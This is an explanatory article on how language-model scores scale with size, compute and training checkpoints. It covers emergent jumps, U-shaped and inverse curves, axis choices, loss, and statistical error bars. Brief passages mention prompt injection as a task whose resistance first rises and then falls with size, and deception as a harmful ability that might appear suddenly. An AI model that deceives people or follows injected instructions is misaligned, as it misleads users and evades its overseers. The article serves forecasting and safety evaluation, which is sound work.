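# Detecting jumps, U-shaped curves and prompt-dependent changes when plotting AI abilities across model sizes and training checkpoints

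## What capability curves show and which shapes matter

A capability curve plots how well a series of AI language models performs one task. The vertical axis shows the score. The horizontal axis shows model size, training computation or training progress, or the release date if the company hasn't published those figures. Researchers use these curves to see how an ability grows and estimate what the next, larger model will be able to do. The estimate is easy when a curve rises steadily. It is harder when a curve stays flat and then jumps, falls and then recovers, or changes shape with the wording of the question.

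### Model size, compute and loss

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and a model's size usually means how many parameters it has, from a few million to several hundred billion. Training consists of many steps, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers trace how an ability developed. The open model family Pythia has 154 checkpoints per training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one at every thousandth step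 up to 143,000.

Size alone is a poor measure of how much training a model has had, since a small model can read more text than a big one. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, takes both into account. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the cost at about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and roughly four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Hence

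C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

The quantity that training pushes down is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A correct token that had a probability of 0.5 counts as 0.69; one that had 0.1 counts as 2.30. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with ample data, the loss follows a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

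L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of 3.37 at 10 million parameters, 2.83 at 100 million and 2.38 at 1 billion, which correspond to typical probabilities of 3.4%, 5.9% and 9.3% for the correct token. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 at any model size. The constants depend on the vocabulary and on how the software splits text into tokens, but researchers have found similar lines for images, video and mathematics. It is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

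### From smooth loss to uneven scores

Most people care less about loss than about whether a model can add, translate or write a working program. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Every benchmark has a chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. This is 25% on four-option questions, 50% on two-option questions and practically zero when the model has to write out a three-digit sum. A model at chance level shows no sign of the ability. If a model scores well below chance, something in the questions must be causing it to give wrong answers.

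Steady loss does not guarantee steady scores. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, collected three counterexamples:

- GPT-3, a model family that OpenAI released in 2020, got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time at every size below 6 billion parameters, 8% of the time at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.
- DeepMind's Gopher stayed under 30% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, at sizes below 6 billion. At 280 billion it scored 60%.
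- A series of Google models for writing programs went from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. One task is a small part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. The comparison makes this combination plausible but does not explain why performance on a given task jumps, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons are unclear. In the addition example, GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the plot cannot show whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually between those sizes.

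### The shapes

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorts capability curves into six kinds: predictable, inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and breakthrough. Only 18 of the 46 tasks it re-examined had predictable curves. The nonmonotonic kind is worth splitting, because a curve that falls and then rises calls for the opposite forecast from one that rises and then falls. Another shape appears only when someone runs the same test with two different prompts (the text that presents the task to the model).

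The scores below are invented. They are percentages on a test of two-option questions, where chance is 50%, for five models of one family.

| Shape | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 52 | 59 | 67 | 75 | 82 |
| Jump | 50 | 51 | 49 | 52 | 86 |
| Inverse | 51 | 46 | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| U-shaped | 51 | 42 | 34 | 47 | 72 |
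| Inverted-U | 52 | 61 | 70 | 58 | 44 |
| Noisy | 52 | 66 | 57 | 78 | 70 |
| Trendless | 51 | 48 | 52 | 49 | 50 |
| Prompt-sensitive cliff, first prompt | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 84 |
| Prompt-sensitive cliff, second prompt | 52 | 60 | 69 | 77 | 85 |

In the smooth rise, each tenfold increase in size adds seven or eight points. In the jump, which much of the literature calls a "breakthrough", the first four models score about as well as random guessing. The inverse curve ends far below chance, with the largest model scoring 27%, so reversing all its answers would score 73%.

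A U-shaped curve at first looks like an inverse one, with scores falling as models grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. On six of them, scores rose again once the models were large enough. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives prompt injection, in which text inside the input is meant to override the user's instructions, as an example of an inverted-U curve. Models first got better at the task with size and then got worse.

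A noisy curve rises overall, but its individual steps vary so much that comparing any two neighbouring models could suggest the wrong direction. A trendless curve has no overall rise or fall. The prompt-sensitive cliff takes two rows because the same five models show a jump with the first prompt and a smooth rise with the second. An analyst who used only one prompt would miss that the shape depends on the prompt.

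These labels describe a task only over the range of model sizes tested, and a different range can change the label. The U-shaped row would be an inverse curve if it stopped after three models, and the jump row would be trendless if it stopped after four. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a real example. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

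### Emergent abilities: two claims in one definition

Wei and colleagues gave the field its standard term for the jump. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability, and that its score on a plot stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above random. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) counts 137 such abilities in the appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper.

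The critical scale for a task varies between model families. Accuracy on three-digit arithmetic rose sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google family. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while a 137-billion LaMDA and the 175-billion GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody has run the expensive experiment needed to separate their effects.

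Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the best-known critique of emergence, identifies two separate properties that make it intriguing. One is sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. The other is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand at what model size this would happen. Unpredictability doesn't follow from an ability's absence in small models, although Wei and colleagues write as though it did when they define emergence (absent in small models, "thus" impossible to extrapolate). Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jumping height grows steadily with practice, while her success rate at the hurdle rises sharply within a short stretch of training. A coach who measures how high she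 jumps every week can still predict the week when this rise will happen.

A curve can also be unpredictable without a jump. The U-shaped row in the table bends over several model sizes, but nobody looking at 51, 42 and 34 would have forecast 72.

Sharpness and unpredictability need different tests. To test for sharpness, the analyst uses every point on the curve and checks whether one step is far larger than the other steps and larger than chance variation would produce. To test for unpredictability, the analyst sets aside the large models' scores, fits a trend to the small models, writes down a forecast and then compares it with the scores set aside. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports a version of the second test under ideal conditions, on four-digit addition plotted against training set size. The data came from a simulation without noise, equivalent to averaging over infinitely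 many training runs. Even so, the fit recovered the rest of the curve only when it included points from training sets of at least 415 examples, very close to the bend. More runs far below the bend would not have helped. This limit applies only to extrapolating the score itself, and some other measurement on the same small models might still have given warning of the bend.

Writers often conflate the claim that an ability is present only in larger models with the claim that it appears suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes "suddenly" in its definition of emergence, although the one-sentence definition from 2022 did not. Readers who see "emergent" in a report therefore have to check which claim the evidence supports.

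### Why the shape matters for forecasts and safety

Small models are cheap to train and relatively safe to test, so developers use them to predict how large ones will perform. In the smooth row of the table, the first four scores rise by an average of 7.7 points per step. Adding that average to the fourth score gives a forecast of 83 for the fifth model, which actually scored 82. The same method gives a forecast of 53 for the jump row, where the fifth model scored 86. An error like this would matter little if the task were three-digit addition, but if the task were finding exploitable flaws in other people's software, a developer relying on the forecast would have trained a dangerous model, and perhaps released it, because the four smaller models had shown no sign of the ability.

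Ganguli and colleagues raised the concern in 2022 that larger models may develop harmful abilities that smaller models lack entirely. Wei and colleagues list deception and the synthesis of harmful content as possible examples. Deep Ganguli, of the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2023) that researchers could not say in which applications the capacity for harm would arise smoothly and in which it would arise unpredictably. An inverted U in a safety property may be worse than a jump, because the smaller models show improvement rather than no change. A developer who saw resistance to prompt injection rise from 52 to 61 to 70 would have reason to feel reassured just before it fell.

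False jumps also do damage. A forecaster who believes one is real will expect more sudden changes than will occur, and a company may hold back a model because of an apparent jump that a better test would have shown to be gradual improvement. A compute threshold for tighter oversight could end up set at the point where a strict scoring rule first produced scores above zero.

A jump that disappears under partial credit can still matter. It may be safe to ignore when forecasting the model's progress, but the strict score is often the right one for judging the consequences of that progress, because many real tasks are chains of steps in which a single failure ruins the result. Windows on Theory adds that people may not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has already solved it.

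### The dispute, and the order of questions

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described jumps as something that happens to models as they grow. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the researcher's choice of scoring rule produces the jumps, and that the same models improve gradually under other rules. But Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that discontinuities remain even with continuous metrics. Later work supports this for some tasks. Berti and colleagues review several experiments in which jumps remained under a more gradual scoring rule, and one in which some runs learned the task and others failed despite identical training setups. Baherwani and colleagues examined the internals of small Pythia models and tied sudden gains to changes in attention patterns, which govern how much each earlier token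 influences the next prediction. The scoring rule therefore seems to explain only some jumps, and we can't tell which ones from the curve alone.

An analyst with a suspicious curve therefore has to work through these questions, in this order:

1. Is the pattern larger than the noise? On a test of 20 questions, one lucky answer moves the score by five points.
2. Does it depend on the scoring rule? If the jump shrinks to a slope when near misses earn credit, the models may have been improving all along.
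3. Does it depend on the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random starting weights and the order of its data? One run per size cannot answer this.
4. Does it depend on the prompt? The table's last two rows would look like different abilities to anyone who tried only one wording.
5. Did something change inside the model at the point where the score moved? Answering this takes access to the model's internals and preferably to closely spaced checkpoints, which the makers of commercial models rarely provide.

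## Choosing the models, the checkpoints and the horizontal axis

Before asking any of these questions, an analyst has to decide which models to plot and what to plot them against. Either choice can create a jump or a dip in a curve, even without any effect from noise, scoring rules or prompts.

### What each axis measures

For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch. The five in this table then had the same further training on mathematical text and worked solutions. The score is the percentage of maths problems for which the most common of the model's 16 answers was right. The compute column gives 6 × N × D for the first, general stage of training.

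| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 14.1 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 14.2 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 19.2 × 10²⁰ | 16.1 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 19.2 × 10²⁰ | 13.2 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 38.4 × 10²⁰ | 26.4 |

When the horizontal axis shows parameters, the score falls slightly with size if the analyst picks the models trained on 80 billion tokens, but nearly doubles if the analyst picks those trained on 160 billion. When the axis shows compute, two models with equal budgets score 16.1 and 13.2, and a line through all five points stays roughly level and then rises sharply. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size helps only once a model has been trained on enough text. They may be right, but two 4-billion-parameter models can't show whether the score rose gradually between them.

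| Axis | In its favour | False pattern it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Easy to find for open models | A fall where a larger model had less or worse text; a jump where only the largest had enough |
| Tokens or steps | Follows one model as it learns, with size and design fixed | A late jump when the developer changes the training settings near the end |
| Compute | Combines size and data, and tracks cost | A zigzag where models with equal budgets split them differently |
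| Loss | Reflects what the model has learned, whatever mix of size and data produced it | Curves that shift or swap places when the text used to measure loss changes |

Release date is a last resort for commercial models, and a later section deals with it.

The choice of which parameters to count matters less than researchers' long disagreement over it suggests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and each gave a reasonable scaling law.

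### Linear and logarithmic scales

Model sizes span several powers of ten, so most plots use a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. The table below uses invented scores that are exactly proportional to model size, for a task where guessing would score practically zero. The last two columns give each model's position on an axis ten centimetres wide.

| Parameters | Score (%) | Linear axis (cm) | Logarithmic axis (cm) |
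|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10 billion | 8 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 100 billion | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The data contain no threshold, but they look like a clear jump on the logarithmic axis. The curve there stays near zero for half its width, rises a little and then climbs 72 points in the last 2.5 centimetres. On the linear axis, the same data form a straight line that rises eight points per centimetre.

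A linear axis distorts in the other direction. On an axis ten centimetres long, the smooth row in the earlier table of shapes would climb from 52 to 75 in the first centimetre and from 75 to 82 over the other nine, so a reader would see a burst of learning followed by a plateau.

The logarithmic axis is the better default because developers plan in multiples of their last budget and want to know what they would gain from the next multiple. Before claiming a threshold from a plot on this axis, though, the analyst should check whether simple proportional growth fits the scores equally well.

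### Gaps between sizes

The GPT-3 models open to outside testers in 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so size increases by factors of 3.7, 5.2 and 26 from one model to the next. If a score rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in size, it rises by 9, 11 and then 21 points across these models. The last rise looks like a jump, especially in a chart that spaces the four models evenly.

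Dividing each step by the logarithm of the size ratio brings all three back to 15 points per tenfold increase. This removes the false jump when growth is even, but it can't locate a real rise within the gap. A score that rose steadily between 10 and 100 billion parameters and was flat on either side would give the same four measurements as one that jumped between 50 and 51 billion. Distinguishing the two requires testing models of intermediate size.

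Open model families are much better suited to this kind of plot. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues picked five families for their dense coverage of sizes and token counts in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Pythia has eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT has seven from 111 million to 13 billion. In both, each model is on average a little over twice the size of the one before.

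The Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The Cerebras-GPT models were each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute therefore grows in proportion to size in Pythia and to the square of size in Cerebras-GPT. If both families gained 20 points per tenfold increase in size, Pythia would gain 20 points per tenfold increase in compute and Cerebras-GPT only 10. Pythia's curve would look twice as steep on a compute axis purely because the developers chose different amounts of training data.

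### Points that differ in more than size

Mixing model families causes worse problems. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the 13-billion-parameter model in Meta's open LLaMA family can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. They credit more training tokens and better filtering of the text. A curve through both models would fall with size, but that would not be inverse scaling. Training text can also contain the test questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspect this is why the INCITE family differed slightly from the others.

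Small models in a family often perform worse than they could because of settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* estimated scaling laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. No law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per size, and the estimate was still unreliable with 16. The law was clear with 64 combinations, but the estimate was accurate only with 256. Good settings were also harder to find for small models. Only 7.9% of random combinations brought the 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. A developer who uses one untested combination for a whole family therefore risks handicapping the small models most, which makes the curve start too low and rise too steeply.

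Later training stages can have a larger effect than size. In one comparison by Qi and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 6% of a set of school maths problems after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and 21% when an extra stage of training on mostly mathematical text came before the fine-tuning. If only the largest model in a plot has had such a stage, or instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and good responses), the plot will show a jump that has little to do with size.

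Plots can also show false drops in ability. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on 350,000 or more examples using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives a reward for correct answers, its scores fell sharply. Its responses had grown so long that they often exceeded the maximum length it could handle.

### Checkpoints taken before the learning rate falls

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on the same amount of text. Developers commonly keep the learning rate high for much of a run and lower it towards the end. The parameters then settle, loss drops, and scores can rise sharply. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models, lowered the rate after about 10 trillion tokens, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a sharp rise in scores from that point. The rise was largest on GSM8K, a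 set of school maths problems, and on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Plotted against tokens, this rise would look like a sudden new ability.

Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of model directly. They trained one model to completion on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, took checkpoints at the same two points from a 160-billion-token run, and fine-tuned all four in the same way. On general multiple-choice tests the complete runs led by less than half a point. On the easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the gap was far wider. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was as follows:

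| Tokens read | Complete run (%) | Mid-run checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 40 billion | 18.0 | 9.4 |

The complete runs show no change between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while the checkpoints show a decline. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to both the unfinished learning-rate schedule and differences in how often the data repeats, so it is unknown how much the learning rate alone contributes.

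Estimates of the effect on loss disagree. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate improved loss by a constant 2.45%. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, adding 40% more parameters would give about the same improvement. The comparison is rough because diffusion models refine a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. A constant improvement would be harmless, since it shifts every point equally. But *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the gain varied with the training settings and was consistently bigger for larger models. If so, a curve made entirely of unfinished checkpoints understates the large models and hides part of the rise, while a curve that joins unfinished small models to a finished large one exaggerates the rise.

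The usual remedy is to keep one long run at a high learning rate and, at each token count of interest, branch off a short run in which the rate is lowered. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tested a constant rate followed by a final lowering phase, using a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, and found that this matched the standard schedule on common benchmarks. Every branch should end at the same rate, because the paper also found that lowering the rate to zero could hurt benchmark scores even as it improved loss. Branching doesn't reduce random variation between neighbouring checkpoints, which the next section covers. A sudden gain while the learning rate is constant needs a different explanation, and a later section covers abrupt learning within a run.

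### The case for loss

Loss is the natural horizontal axis if models with the same loss have the same abilities, whether they reached it through size or through more training text. Du and colleagues tested this by training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens from one mixture of English and Chinese text. They ran 12 benchmarks on checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. The three models' scores formed separate curves on most tasks when plotted against compute, but fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. The final scores of 28 smaller models, each trained with a complete learning-rate schedule, also largely fell on common curves when plotted against loss.

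Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually. MMLU and C-Eval still showed this pattern when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. They therefore replaced size with loss in Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

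The new definition accounts for the old one. Suppose an ability appears once loss falls below a threshold η, and loss depends on size as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. The ability then appears at the size

N* = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Kaplan and colleagues' formula, in which L∞ is zero, gives 2.7 billion parameters for a loss threshold of 2.2. A threshold of 2.3 corresponds to 1.5 billion and one of 2.1 to 5.1 billion, so misreading the bend by 0.1 nearly halves or doubles the predicted size. These sizes aren't forecasts for Du and colleagues' models, which used different text and tokens.

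There is also less evidence for the threshold than for the common curve. Only the three large runs crossed it. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. The largest Pythia model also stayed close to chance on MMLU and GSM8K, the only two of the four that Du and colleagues checked. The four benchmarks are two pairs of similar tests. Even if we accept the result, the curve bends and then climbs gradually, which supports the claim that an ability is absent and then present better than the claim that it arrives all at once.

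Nor does the figure of 2.2 carry over to other families. Loss per token depends on the training text and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Researchers get round the second problem by measuring every model on the same validation text, which no model trained on, and converting the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

A model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token and an average of 4.4 bytes per token has a loss of 0.72 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and an average of 3.8 bytes per token has a loss of 0.76 bits per byte, so it predicts text less well despite its lower loss per token.

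### How often loss predicts a score

The choice of validation text can also cause a problem. Lourie and colleagues re-examined results that Samir Gadre's team published in 2024 for models trained on different collections of web text, including C4 and RedPajama. They plotted the same scores against loss on two validation texts, C4 and a sample of code in 100 programming languages.

- On HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of a scene, models from the two collections shared one curve when the axis was loss on C4. With loss on code, training on C4 looked much better.
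- On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better with loss on C4, and C4 looked better with loss on code.

These plots show the same scores at different horizontal positions. Training a model on a collection with more code will lower its loss on code, which moves it along the axis whether or not it has improved at CoQA.

Lourie and colleagues' count of 18 predictable tasks out of 46, or 39%, comes from the same data. Predictable here means that the scores lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss:

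score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to each task.

Lourie and colleagues then asked whether a task's curve keeps its shape from one study to the next. They evaluated 200 checkpoints from another team on C4 and compared the ten tasks that both teams had used. The curves for three of them differed. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the first study and rose cleanly in the second. The studies differed in architecture, prompts and number of answer options, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changed the curve. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, looked trendless in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. MMLU rose in both studies, but the curves differed in noise and shape. Lourie and colleagues had to leave another test, SIQA, out of their analysis because the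 first study's software contained a version with wrong answers in its key.

The 39% depends on judgement about how curves look, because Lourie and colleagues state no numerical cut-offs for their six kinds of curve. Inverse curves are easy to recognize, but whether a curve counts as noisy or predictable depends on how much scatter the sorter tolerates. Moving up to five borderline tasks into or out of the predictable group would put the share between 28% and 50%. The broad finding would still hold, since even at 50% a simple extrapolation would fail on half of these benchmarks. But a later study that found 45% would not be evidence of improvement. The sorting would be more trustworthy if the rules were fixed in advance and two people applied them without seeing the task names, then reported how often they disagreed.

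### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest support for treating models with equal loss as equally able in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test whether changing one ingredient of training at a time moved the curve of test loss against validation loss. Different training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the usual transformer with Mamba, an architecture without attention, usually moved it only slightly. Model size, context length and the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that turns prediction errors into parameter adjustments) had little or no effect. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) found the same pattern for individual tokens. Changing the optimizer or architecture shifted the loss on all tokens by roughly the same amount,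 while training text from a different source could change which tokens were hard for a model to predict.

But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured ability as the loss on correct answers rather than accuracy. Their formula fits Mamba on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, although Mamba never beats chance there. Accuracy can stay flat or jump even when two losses are closely related. On the same benchmark, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the wrong options, the share fell to 40%.

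*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used accuracy, and its runs fell on one curve whatever their size or data strategy. But it averaged accuracy over five tasks, which can hide a jump in any one of them. For harder tasks such as GSM8K, where small models score close to zero, it used loss on the answer instead.

The counterexamples mostly involve single hard tasks, unusual architectures or fine-tuning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Adding parameters kept lowering the general loss, but beyond a certain size the loss on GSM8K answers could rise. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers reached a clearly lower loss than a narrow one with 256 layers after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on benchmarks. *Weight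 Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. Some had similar losses but different scores after fine-tuning.

Two other papers report that new methods produced gains that loss does not fully reflect. *Nexus* (2026) presents an optimizer that improves benchmark scores while leaving loss almost unchanged. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained small models on the output of simple algorithms before ordinary text. It studied the benefits mainly in multi-step reasoning and found that they didn't always show in the loss. Both papers test their own methods, which creates an incentive to find such gains, so independent replication would help. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) is weaker evidence. Two 130-million-parameter models differed by 0.017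 in loss and averaged 41.7% and 42.0% on seven tasks, but models this small score near chance on several of those tasks, so the averages might not reveal a real difference in ability.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a reason for the exceptions: averaging the loss over all tokens discards information. They trained small neural networks to forecast a model's later benchmark accuracy from the first 20% of its training run. One network received only the past accuracies. A second also received the average probability the model gave to correct tokens, and did worse than the first on eight of ten standard benchmarks. A third received each token's probability instead of the average, and did better than both on all ten. Formulas that map average loss to accuracy also generalized poorly to unfamiliar model families. Even with the true future loss supplied, their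 errors were about four times as large on those families as on new runs of familiar ones.

Loss is still the best horizontal axis for a single model family trained on one body of text, because the departures reported so far from the scores that loss predicts are mostly small compared with a jump of 30 or 40 points. But it is a poor axis for comparing different families.

### A minimum specification

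To show whether a curve jumps, a set of models should meet the conditions below. The numbers in these conditions are judgements based on what Pythia and Cerebras-GPT already offer.

- It has at least six sizes covering a hundredfold range, and no model is more than three times the size of the one before.
- All models share the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. They read either the same number of tokens or the same number per parameter, and the plot states which.
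- The developer has tuned the training settings separately at the small sizes.
- Every plotted point comes after the learning rate has fallen to the same final level, in a complete run or a branch.
- Either no model has had fine-tuning or all have had the same fine-tuning.
- The analyst records loss in bits per byte on at least two validation texts, so that a curve which depends on the choice of text gives itself away.
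- Prompts, answer options and the version of the testing software stay fixed, and the analyst saves the probabilities for each question as well as the total score.
- The sizes on either side of a suspected jump have several training runs with different seeds.

A set that fails only the first condition can still show that the largest model has an ability the others lack, but not how abruptly the ability appeared.

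## Small test sets and noisy checkpoints

A well-chosen set of models can still produce a jagged curve because every score is an estimate. A test contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked. The model might answer the same question differently on a second try, and a checkpoint saved slightly earlier or later would have scored a little higher or lower.

### An interval for every point

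Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error, which is the typical distance between this score and the score on the whole pool, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a model that gets 25% of 200 questions right, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 3.1 points, so the interval runs from 19% to 31%.

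| Questions | Interval at 25% correct | Interval at 50% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 8.5 points | ± 9.8 points |
| 200 | ± 6.0 | ± 6.9 |
| 1,000 | ± 2.7 | ± 3.1 |
| 14,000 | ± 0.7 | ± 0.8 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The inverse row in the earlier table of shapes begins with a fall from 51 to 46, which could easily be noise on a test of 200 questions.

This formula often gives an interval that is too narrow. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported ± 6 should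 be between ± 10 and ± 15. The formula also works badly on short tests. In the extreme case, when a model gets 20 out of 20 right, it gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that below a few hundred questions the formula usually gives intervals that are far too narrow, and recommends Bayesian and other alternatives.

Part of the uncertainty comes from chance in the model's answers, and asking each question several times reduces that part. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason,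 ten answers to each of 200 questions can't be treated as answers to 2,000 different questions. The analyst should average the ten answers to each question first, then apply the general formula, √(variance of the 200 averages / 200).

### Comparing neighbouring models on the same questions

A jump or a dip is a difference between two scores. If the two models are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than either model's own standard error. But the models on a capability curve usually answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question can give a narrower confidence interval.

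Suppose a smaller model gets 50 of 200 questions right and a larger one gets 64, a rise from 25% to 32%. Their answers (invented here) overlap as follows:

| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 44 | 6 |
| Smaller model wrong | 20 | 130 |

If we treat the two scores as coming from separate tests, they differ by 7 ± 8.8 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The paired method gives each question a value of +1 if only the larger model got it right, −1 if only the smaller one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 7 points, but its standard error is only 2.5 points, so the interval is 7 ± 4.9 and excludes zero. The 174 questions that both models got right or both got wrong no longer add noise. Of the other 26, only the larger model got 20 right and only the smaller one got 6 right. In 26 flips, a fair coin would produce a split at least that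 uneven less than 1% of the time.

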